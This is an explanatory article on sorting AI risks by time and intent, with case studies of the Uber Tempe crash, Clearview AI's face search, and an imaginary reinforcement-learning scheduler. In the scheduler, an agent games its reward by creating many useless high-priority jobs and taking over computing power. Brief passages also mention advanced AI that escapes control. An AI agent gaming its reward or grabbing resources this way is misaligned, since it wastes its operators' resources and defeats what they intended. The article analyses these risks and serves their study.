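# Sorting AI risks by time and intent: near term or long term, accident or misuse

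## The two questions and the four cells

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in different ways. A driverless car can misread the road and crash. A fraudster can use a language model to write thousands of convincing emails. Many researchers also worry about systems that do not exist yet, which might escape human control or give one group of people enormous power. Introductions to the subject often sort these dangers with two questions. The first is whether the danger comes from AI systems that exist or soon will, or from far more capable ones. The second is whether the harm would be unintended or would result from somebody's deliberate use of the system. Combining the answers gives a two-by-two grid with four cells.

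| | Accident (the system behaves in a way its developers and users did not intend) | Misuse (people deliberately use the system in an unethical way) |
|---|---|---|
| Near term (systems that exist or are about to) | A self-driving car misjudges its surroundings and crashes | A fraudster automates phishing emails; a company exploits personal data |
| Long term (systems far more capable than those of the grid's own day) | A highly capable system pursues the wrong goal and people cannot stop it | A would-be dictator uses such a system to take power |

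The columns separate harms by intent. An "accident" here is a harm that nobody intended, even if someone is to blame for it, so a car crash caused by sloppy engineering counts as an accident. Lawyers also distinguish negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, from recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The grid has no separate place for either, and both tend to end up in the accident column.

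Risks in the misuse column involve deliberate use, but not necessarily deliberate harm. A company that secretly trades in its customers' personal data misuses the technology even if it means them no harm. Malicious use is the part of misuse in which the user intends harm.

The rows separate systems by how capable they are compared with current systems. Some writers use "near term" and "long term" for other things, such as how soon a harm arrives.

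### Avin's slide and its relatives

Avin (2018) showed an early version of the grid on a slide headed "Risk Quadrants" in *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a Cambridge lecture given on 1 March. Shahar Avin, who worked at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, labelled one column "Accident Risk (AI Safety)" and the other "Malicious Use Risk (AI Security)", so each column also stood for a research community. He listed readings in three of the cells. The near-term accident cell had two technical papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the second of which describes small simulated worlds for testing whether a learning program behaves safely. The near-term malicious use cell had *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report Avin helped write. The long-term accident cell had *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.

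The fourth cell contains only a typed sad face. Avin may have meant that nobody had written the equivalent book yet, or that the prospect was too grim for a citation. Near the end of the lecture, he listed four topics for the cell: race dynamics, power distribution, human prediction and mechanism design, and ubiquitous surveillance. (Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce a chosen result.) The list is odd for a column about malice. Surveillance can be malicious, but developers can race each other without anyone intending harm, and some later writers treat such pressures as a separate kind of risk.

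His lists for the other cells are longer and more settled. He divided near-term accidents into faults of specification, where the designers gave the system the wrong objective, and robustness, where the system fails in conditions it was not ready for. He put long-term accidents under the motto "Competence, not malice", followed by theoretical ideas about why a very capable system with the wrong goal would be dangerous. For near-term malicious use, he listed attacks on computers, on physical targets and on politics, including profiling and surveillance by governments.

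The podcast interview *51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021) covered the same grid without a picture. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, divided the subject into "four quadrants along two axes". For near-term accident, he asked whether self-driving cars are safe. For near-term misuse, he asked how corporations use people's data, which would not fit well under Avin's heading of malicious use. He called long-term misuse "not really an issue" at that time. Researchers understood artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to act across nearly the whole range of human tasks) so poorly that, in his view, nobody could have made one do what they wanted, so it hardly mattered who controlled it. If developers did learn to make such systems obey, it would matter again whom the systems obeyed.

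Avin may not have been the first to draw the grid, and tables that cross intent with some notion of time are older than his lecture. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) made an eight-cell table by crossing two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes: someone made the system dangerous on purpose, someone made a mistake, something in the environment intervened (such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory), or the system changed itself. Time here means the stage in one system's life, so a system of any capability could occupy either row. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) reduced a similar scheme to a two-by-two table: on purpose or by mistake, before or after deployment. This table has the same shape as the grid but covers only kinds of risk that had already materialised, so all of it would fit inside the grid's top row.

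Yampolskiy also ranked the dangers in nearly the opposite order to Miles. He thought deliberate design was the worst case, because someone who builds a malevolent system on purpose can also give it every other kind of fault, and because little could prevent this once AI is widespread. They disagree mainly about whether a bad actor needs control. Miles had in mind someone who wants an AGI to carry out a plan, while Yampolskiy included people who want destruction, for whom a system that nobody can control may be enough.

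Other introductions dropped one axis or replaced both. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) distinguished strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors respond to advanced AI, from misalignment risks, which depend on whether the systems reliably do what people want. *How could AI governance go wrong?*, a talk given to a Cambridge student audience in February 2022, had no time axis. It divided risks into accident, misuse and structural risk, illustrated respectively with paper clips, "some very bad men" and nuclear war. The grid's distinction between accident and misuse has been adopted more widely than its distinction between near and long term.

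### How accident and misuse became a pair

The distinction between accident and misuse was already in use in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, explained why it would make AI a priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky based the case on "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The misuse risk was that "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions" would use AI as an enormously powerful tool. The accident risk was that a capable system would pursue a goal its programmers had specified badly, or fail to detect that its circumstances had changed. He thought a global catastrophe caused by such an accident was unlikely overall, because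 he expected people to take precautions, but likely enough to matter given the stakes.

Karnofsky's essay said that these risks did not apply to the AI systems of the day, so his accident and misuse categories both belong in the bottom row of the later grid. He also needed a third heading, "other risks", for harm that comes from widespread use of AI without any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that worsens inequality. He expected to spend less effort on these other risks because such changes would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

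A few weeks later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave "accident" its standard technical meaning. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can follow when people design an AI system badly. In the fuller definition, a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. The paper sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example throughout.

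The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase because its objective doesn't include vases. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. This is reward hacking, in which the program satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. In other cases the designer has the right objective but can't check it often. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, for example, but it can't ask about every object. Finally, the objective may be right but the learning may fail. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical socket to find out what happens. Or it may take habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Researchers call this last problem distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and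 in use.

All of these faults are engineering problems, and none requires a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues chose such problems deliberately, because they thought extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion and they wanted problems that people could run experiments on immediately. So within about a month, Karnofsky used "accident" for catastrophes that no existing system could cause, and Amodei's group used it for faults in ordinary machine learning. *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*, a Future of Life Institute podcast released soon after the paper, also explicitly covered the study of short-term versus long-term risks.

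Some people in the AI safety community saw an advantage in this breadth. A 2017 proposal was to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk", because accidents vary widely in severity. Someone who finds superintelligence far-fetched can still agree that a racially biased algorithm or a car crash is an accident worth preventing, and the debate can then be about how large an accident to worry about. The proposal effectively joined the near-term and long-term cells of the accident column. One reader pointed out an obvious drawback, which was that an engineer might agree to "preventing accidents" with safer cars in mind while the speaker meant the end of humanity.

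In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called the division between accidents and misuse "a prevailing approach in the field". Their definitions match the grid's columns most closely. Misuse covers the possibility that people use AI "in an unethical manner", most clearly when their motives are malicious, and accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that AI can also raise risk by changing the incentives people face, even when nobody misuses it and no system malfunctions.

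### What each label suggests doing

The labels have lasted partly because each points towards a set of remedies. If the trouble is a person with bad aims, one can deny that person the tool or deter its use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention reviewing AI research before publication, so that dangerous capabilities do not spread, and punishing offenders to deter others. Companies can also restrict access to a finished model. According to an introductory article, *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, in early 2024 Western companies ran the most advanced models on their own computers and let customers reach them only through a controlled connection. A company in that position can refuse uses it dislikes. The article adds that this might change as powerful models become available to smaller actors, which is the main weakness of any remedy that depends on someone controlling access.

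If the risk is that a system goes wrong even though its users mean well, the work focuses on the system itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name two aims for this work, interpretability and robustness. Interpretability means that people can see, at least roughly, why a system behaves as it does. Robustness means that it does not fail catastrophically when it meets an error or a new situation. Karnofsky had divided the work similarly in 2016, with technical research for accidents and strategy and policy for misuse, and he suggested starting the misuse work with surveillance and drones. Open Philanthropy later described its programme in much the same way, with technical research to reduce accidents and policy work to prepare society for major advances.

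Remedies for accidents and remedies for misuse are poor substitutes for each other. A perfectly robust model works as reliably for a fraudster as for anyone else. Background checks on users do nothing about a self-driving car that can't recognise a bicycle. *What are accident and misuse risks?*, a question-and-answer page for newcomers, makes the second point when it describes accident risk as what remains "even if designed and used with the best intent".

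### A scheduler that makes its own work

Avin's lecture uses an imaginary case to show how a near-term accident might unfold. A large technology company develops machine learning systems and runs a cloud computing business. It uses a reinforcement learning package, developed in-house, to assign computing jobs to its machines more efficiently. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a higher numerical reward. This agent assigns tasks based on the current load on each machine, the queue of incoming tasks and historical data. Its reward is "priority-weighted time-to-execute", so quick completion of urgent jobs counts most.

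The agent performs well in a test environment and the company rolls it out. A few months later the system begins to run out of memory. An infrastructure engineer switches it from a fixed-capacity setting to a load-balanced one, presumably to spread its work over more machines. A feedback loop follows, in which the agent creates more and more reinforcement learning tasks, each with very high priority.

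Avin doesn't spell out the loop, but a reward of this kind makes one easy to construct. Suppose the agent does better the lower the average completion time, with each job weighted by its priority. Ten ordinary jobs of priority 1, at 60 minutes each, give an average of 60 minutes. Now let the agent add 90 jobs of its own at priority 10, which take one minute each. The weighted average becomes

(10 × 1 × 60 + 90 × 10 × 1) ÷ (10 × 1 + 90 × 10) = 1,500 ÷ 910 ≈ 1.6 minutes.

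No ordinary job has finished any sooner. Even if the extra load doubled every ordinary job's time to 120 minutes, the average would be only about 2.3 minutes, so the agent still has an incentive to continue.

This case combines three of the faults that Amodei's group described. The useless jobs are reward hacking. The wasted computing power is a side effect, because the reward leaves out the total that the agent consumes. The engineer's change also caused distributional shift by putting the agent in conditions that its tests had not covered.

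This is a near-term accident on the grid, because reinforcement learning existed in 2018 and nobody at the company wanted the runaway jobs. The engineer changed the setting deliberately, but a deliberate act is misuse only if the use is unethical, and this was routine maintenance. The label is a fairly good guide to the remedies. Restricting access would have achieved nothing, since the engineer should have had access. Tests under altered settings or a hard limit on the number of jobs the agent can create might have caught the fault.

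This case is less clearly near term than it is an accident. Avin's topics for long-term accidents include "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that some intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. An agent that takes over computing power because this raises its reward is a small example of this. It stays in the near-term row because somebody at the company can still find the jobs and stop them.

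### Four tests for a classification

Four tests seem reasonable for judging the grid as a classification. Does every risk fit in a cell? Does each fit in only one? Would different people sort the same risks the same way? Does knowing a risk's cell help anyone decide what to do about it?

The largest body of evidence on the first test comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a regularly extended database. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The team coded 1,480 of them (86%) by cause, using a scheme it had developed from Yampolskiy's table. Of the coded risks, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and roughly 30% had been presented without a clear intent. These figures describe how people write about risks, since the coders relied on the wording of each source. With more detail, some of the unclear risks might well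 fit one side or the other, but until then a table with only two columns has no place for them. Karnofsky had already needed a heading for "other".

Covering every risk while giving each a single place is hard. Slattery and colleagues observed that many frameworks aim to be comprehensive and let categories overlap, while others stay simple and leave things out. Their own scheme by cause allows each risk only one value for intent, and uses an "other" option to do so. Yampolskiy admitted that most of the problems he listed could go in several categories, and he filed each where he thought it most likely to occur. Avin's lecture also has overlapping categories. It lists "adversaries" among near-term accident problems, as a challenge to robustness, and "adversarial examples", inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model, under malicious use. Both placements make sense because an attacker with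 a motive is exploiting a flaw in the model.

There is little evidence on whether different people would sort the same risks the same way. Slattery's team had a single reviewer code each risk, with discussion where needed, and reports no formal study of agreement between independent users. Disputes over wording suggest that they often might not agree. In the comments under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rob Bensinger proposed asking whether the people who turned on an AGI wanted it to kill everyone. Under that test, a company that knowingly takes a risk with a dangerous system and causes a disaster without wanting that outcome has had an accident. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as unethical use, so a reader could just as well call the same case misuse.

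Usefulness is separate from all of these. Sorting risks alphabetically would give every risk exactly one place, and everybody would agree on the result, but no one would learn what to do about any of them. A label can also be correct and still leave out what matters most for prevention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) took three problems from the 2016 paper, matched each to a real case, and looked for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a similar worry about "accident" and "misuse" as a pair, since both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, the bad user or the faulty system, when the chain of causes is often much longer. For the scheduler, "accident" is useful because it points the company to its test procedures rather than its staff records. "Near term" adds much less, only that the company can start now.

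## Near-term accident: the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo sport utility vehicle that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

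The crash belongs in the near-term accident cell because the technology already existed, nobody intended to kill Herzberg, and the software failed to recognize that a person was crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent 20 months investigating. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes both faulty software and a series of decisions by people who had reason to expect problems.

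### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. At 44 mph, the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, so it had enough time.

Before braking, however, the software had to predict that her path would cross the car's. It first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

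Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software treated her as a series of new objects, none of which had a history of moving towards the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
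| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around |
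| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, but the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path, because its designers had not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the goals it assigned to pedestrians. The software could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

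The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, though no alarm alerted her. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

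A rough calculation suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph without the pause. The software also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second that passed. If braking had begun immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have lost about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. The main failure came in the four seconds before that, when the software had detected her but repeatedly failed to predict her path.

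A second braking system might have saved Herzberg. Volvo sells this model with automatic emergency braking that recognises pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But a British organisation, Thatcham Research, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly.

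That left Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

### A test programme without a safety department

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of defences against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited as factors Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had affected her judgement.

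Complacency made the driver's failure foreseeable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Research the NTSB reviewed found that people are worse at spotting failures when failures are rare. So as the software improves, the human backup gets less reliable, and a company has to add something to compensate.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's behaviour on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simplified tablet, which it said allowed it to run more test vehicles. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, as Fortune (2019) reported.

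The cars had cameras pointed at the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking Uber's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management. One result was that the software's designers made no provision for jaywalkers, even though the unit's trainers taught drivers to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers.

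Arizona had few requirements for testing self-driving cars. A company testing with a person in the car didn't have to apply for permission or explain how it would keep that person attentive.

### One guilty plea

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, eight months before the NTSB's final report, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The office gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

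Vasquez's case took more than five years. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*, her lawyers argued that Uber shared the responsibility because it had put only one person in the car and disabled the automatic braking. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she successfully completed probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article.

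The driver was originally charged with negligent homicide, which could have brought eight years in prison. She instead admitted "recklessly endangering another person", as quoted in newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). Recklessness is normally a more blameworthy state of mind than negligence, but her sentence was lighter because endangerment punishes someone for creating a risk rather than for a death.

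### Did engineers take the risk to impress the boss?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to argue that an apparent accident can begin with incentives. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit because of its poor market prospects.

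Their essay appeared in February 2019, when only the NTSB's preliminary findings were available. Those findings fit the technical part of the story fairly well. As KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* summarises them, the software determined that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had set it up not to do so while the computer was driving. Uber explained at the time that this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

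The final report changes the picture. "Detected early enough" is true only in the sense that the sensors registered an object. Uber's software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it happened, by which time its braking limits made the crash unavoidable. The early commentators who blamed brittle perception were therefore closer to the truth than the essay suggests. (Volvo's system might still have prevented the crash, so the essay isn't wrong that a working emergency brake would have helped.)

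The essay also combines two separate decisions into a single disabled brake. Uber switched off Volvo's system because of radar interference and conflicting commands, and added the one-second pause to its own system because of false alarms. The second reason resembles the fear of oversensitive braking in the essay, but the final report doesn't mention worry about looking worse than competitors or pressure to impress the chief executive.

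That silence doesn't refute the claim, because the NTSB relied largely on the companies to explain the reasons behind the design, and a company is unlikely to volunteer that its engineers were afraid for their jobs. But the claim about motive rests on press reports, so it should carry less weight than the timeline, which comes from recorded data.

The final report offers better evidence for a structural reading in how Uber staffed its cars and how the state regulated them. Uber removed the second person from each car partly to get more cars on the road, and Arizona allowed it. In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two people or one with enhanced training. Uber had been testing in Tempe at up to 45 mph with one person. By late 2019, all the developers testing in Pennsylvania had two people in each car. The comparison is only suggestive,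 because the guidance was voluntary and came out after the crash, when any company would have been more careful.

### From negligence to recklessness

American criminal law commonly ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy. A person acts purposely if they want the harmful result, knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow, recklessly if they are aware of the risk, and negligently if they are unaware of it. Harm for which nobody is at fault ranks below all four.

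This scale applies to people, not software, so calling the crash a software failure leaves open how much anyone was to blame.

The crash isn't misuse in any ordinary sense, because none of the people involved wanted a death or could have been practically certain of one that night. Their conduct could still fall anywhere between recklessness and blameless error. Only Vasquez's case has been through a court, so how much blame the others deserve is a matter of judgement.

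Vasquez admitted recklessness. She knew about the phone ban, and earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Complacency complicates this a little, because someone who has completed a route 73 times without disaster may no longer notice the risk of looking away, and that is closer to negligence than to recklessness. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. That is a fair question about the job, but a weaker defence for someone who was watching television.

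The engineers knew the risk of leaving emergencies to the driver during their one-second pause. Whether they were reckless depends on whether that risk was justified. Needless hard braking is also dangerous. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say that hard braking caused those crashes, but it accepted that a short pause might be technically reasonable. It was more critical of combining the pause with a design that didn't brake when braking could only soften an impact. The failure to provide for jaywalkers looks more like negligence, since anyone who asked the company's own drivers would have heard about them.

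The finding that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk" of complacency describes something close to negligence by its managers. But managers had caught 18 drivers using phones. If the people who removed the second person from the cars knew about those violations, their decision was much closer to recklessness. Neither the published findings nor the prosecutor's unexplained letter establishes who knew what.

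Arizona's officials had the least direct connection to the crash, and criminal law rarely applies to a decision not to regulate. Their failure to regulate before March 2018 was negligent at most, in the ordinary sense of the word. It became harder to excuse after the crash, when the risk was known. The state suspended Uber's testing, but in November 2019 other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had.

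"Accident" covers all of these positions. It correctly reports that nobody meant to kill Herzberg, and it says nothing about the difference between an engineer weighing one hazard against another and a manager who may have ignored repeated warnings. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, refused to use the word at all. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, he wrote that accidents are unforeseeable, and that this crash was "predictable and avoidable". He was using a narrower meaning than the grid's, but his complaint shows how easily the word can sound like an excuse. (A similar dispute about catastrophic risks belongs with the long-term cases.)

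### Is the fault in the design process?

Landsberg's objection also applies to the technical meaning of "accident" that Amodei's group introduced in 2016, which requires harmful and unexpected results. It is not obvious whose expectations count. The software's designers may not have expected a jaywalker, but the company's trainers did.

The 2016 paper sorts problems by where in the process things went wrong. When Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe quote this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, they insert "technical AI design" before "process". The added words show the limit of this method, because a fault that starts in a staffing decision or a state's rules has no obvious category.

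The method of matching the 2016 categories to real cases also works on the Tempe crash. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described "safe exploration", the problem of how a system can learn by trying things without doing something disastrous. Testing an unfinished driving system on a public road raises the same problem, except that the company and the state decided where the exploring happened and who was exposed to it. Scalable oversight, where people can check only a small part of what a system does, fits less well. Uber was supposed to have a person checking all the time, but her attention failed, and so did her supervisors' attention to her. Distributional shift, the difference between training and use, fits worst, because jaywalkers were a normal part of the road that the design didn't account for.

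In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) later raised a similar objection to the International AI Safety Report. He studies what he calls the sociotechnical and political nature of AI systems, which means he treats the software, the people around it and the institutions that govern it as one system.

There is still a good case for describing the crash in technical terms. Afterwards, Uber changed the software to remember an object's past positions, allow for jaywalking, and brake without the pause. When Uber simulated the crash with the new version, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. Although Uber ran the simulation itself, it was a direct test of specific changes. Nobody can test the effect of a better safety culture in the same way. An engineer can also use technical categories to identify what to repair,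 while "inadequate safety culture" can describe almost any organisation after something has gone wrong.

But most of those repairs were possible earlier. Once Uber and Volvo worked on the radar interference, for example, they solved it within nine months. The technical frame explains why the car failed to predict Herzberg's path, but not why a car with that weakness was on a 45 mph road at night with one distracted person supervising it. Preventing the next crash requires both explanations. A company that has only the first will probably fix how its cars handle jaywalkers and then be surprised by a different failure.

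### What a clean record can show

Uber's record before the crash could have looked reassuring. In 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car. The fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, without killing anyone.

For deaths, however, 560,000 miles is very little. People driving in the United States kill somebody a little more than once in every 100 million miles. Take the rate as 1.2. A fleet fifty times as deadly would be expected to cause

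560,000 × 50 × 1.2 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.34 deaths

on that distance, which gives it about a 71% chance of causing none. The managers' 50,000 uneventful trips were nearly as poor a guide to safety as the driver's 73. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need about 250 million miles without a single death.

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Comparisons with human drivers often use injuries or airbag deployments, which are more common than deaths and so can be counted over shorter distances. The result still depends on how well the two groups match. Human drivers don't report many minor crashes, and their average figures include driving on motorways, in bad weather and in old cars, which a taxi fleet may avoid. A low injury rate is also only indirect evidence about deaths, because the rare situations that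 kill people may not be the ones that cause most injuries.

California requires companies to report how often their software hands control back to a person or a person takes over. The NTSB noted the criticism that a company can improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control. The agency wanted regulators to review safety plans before testing began, and recommended that the federal government should require companies to submit these plans and should then evaluate them. Submission was voluntary at the time. Sixteen companies had submitted a plan, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

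## Near-term misuse: a company that built a face search engine from scraped photographs

A company's handling of personal data is a standard example of near-term misuse, and Robert Miles used it in his interview. Clearview AI, a New York company that sells a face search engine, is an unusually well-documented case. Regulators and courts in several countries have examined it since *The New York Times* exposed its business in January 2020. They mostly agree about what the company does but disagree about whether it is legal.

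### From a web page to a match

Clearview AI builds its database with crawlers, programs that search the public internet for pictures of faces. In a press release, the company lists its sources as news media, websites that publish police mugshots, public social media and "many other open sources". It copies each picture along with its web address and any attached text.

A machine learning program then turns the face into a facial vector, a list of numbers that describes its geometry. According to Britain's Upper Tribunal in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a customer uploads a photograph, perhaps a still from a security camera. Clearview's system searches for images with the same or similar vectors and returns the closest ones in a report.

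"Similar" here means that two lists of numbers are a short distance apart. Vectors of this kind usually have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose the uploaded face becomes (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the database holds one face at (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) and another at (0.9, 0.1, 0.5). The distance to the first is 0.1. The distance to the second is

√(0.7² + 0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.0,

so the first is a likely match and the second is probably somebody else. Clearview's software stores similar faces close together, according to the IAPP's *UK First-tier Tribunal overturns ICO enforcement action against Clearview AI*. (The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.)

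Each match links back to the page it came from, so a single photograph of a stranger can lead to a name and, depending on the pages, to the person's friends, politics and religion. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit made this point in a July 2026 opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

Clearview claimed to have more than 20 billion images in 2022 and more than 30 billion in 2023. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal said only "tens of billions". Even a very accurate system would make mistakes at that scale. If it wrongly accepted one image in every 100 million, a search of 30 billion would return about 300 pictures of the wrong people. Clearview describes its results as leads that need supporting evidence. A false match that gets someone arrested would be an accident on the grid, but the complaints that make Clearview an example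 of misuse would remain even if every match were correct.

### Who can search

Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. One was the department store chain Macy's, which became a defendant in the American lawsuits. The plaintiffs also say Clearview once gave access to political allies, including some members of Congress.

Clearview decided in May 2020 to drop its commercial clients. In October 2026 one of its lawyers told a British court that the company had 236 clients, as reported in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Of these, 190 were police, federal investigative or military bodies, and the rest also worked in law enforcement or national security. The company now sells to a much narrower group, but its database still consists mostly of people no police force is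 looking for.

### What regulators and courts decided

The Dutch Data Protection Authority made the most detailed finding against the company on 16 May 2024. It applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which requires a legal basis for processing personal data and sets stricter limits on biometric data such as facial vectors. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands and broke the rule on biometric data. It also failed to inform people adequately, ignored two people who asked what data it held on them, and had no representative in the EU. The authority fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders to end the violations. Together, the orders effectively require it to stop its current operations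 in the EU, as the Library of Congress explained in *Netherlands* (2024).

The British court case against Clearview has so far been about whether British law applies to the company. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal overturned both the fine and the order. As Lubbock (2023) explained in *Clearview AI victorious on a fact specific exemption*, the tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in the UK, but ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction because the relevant customers were all foreign law enforcement bodies.

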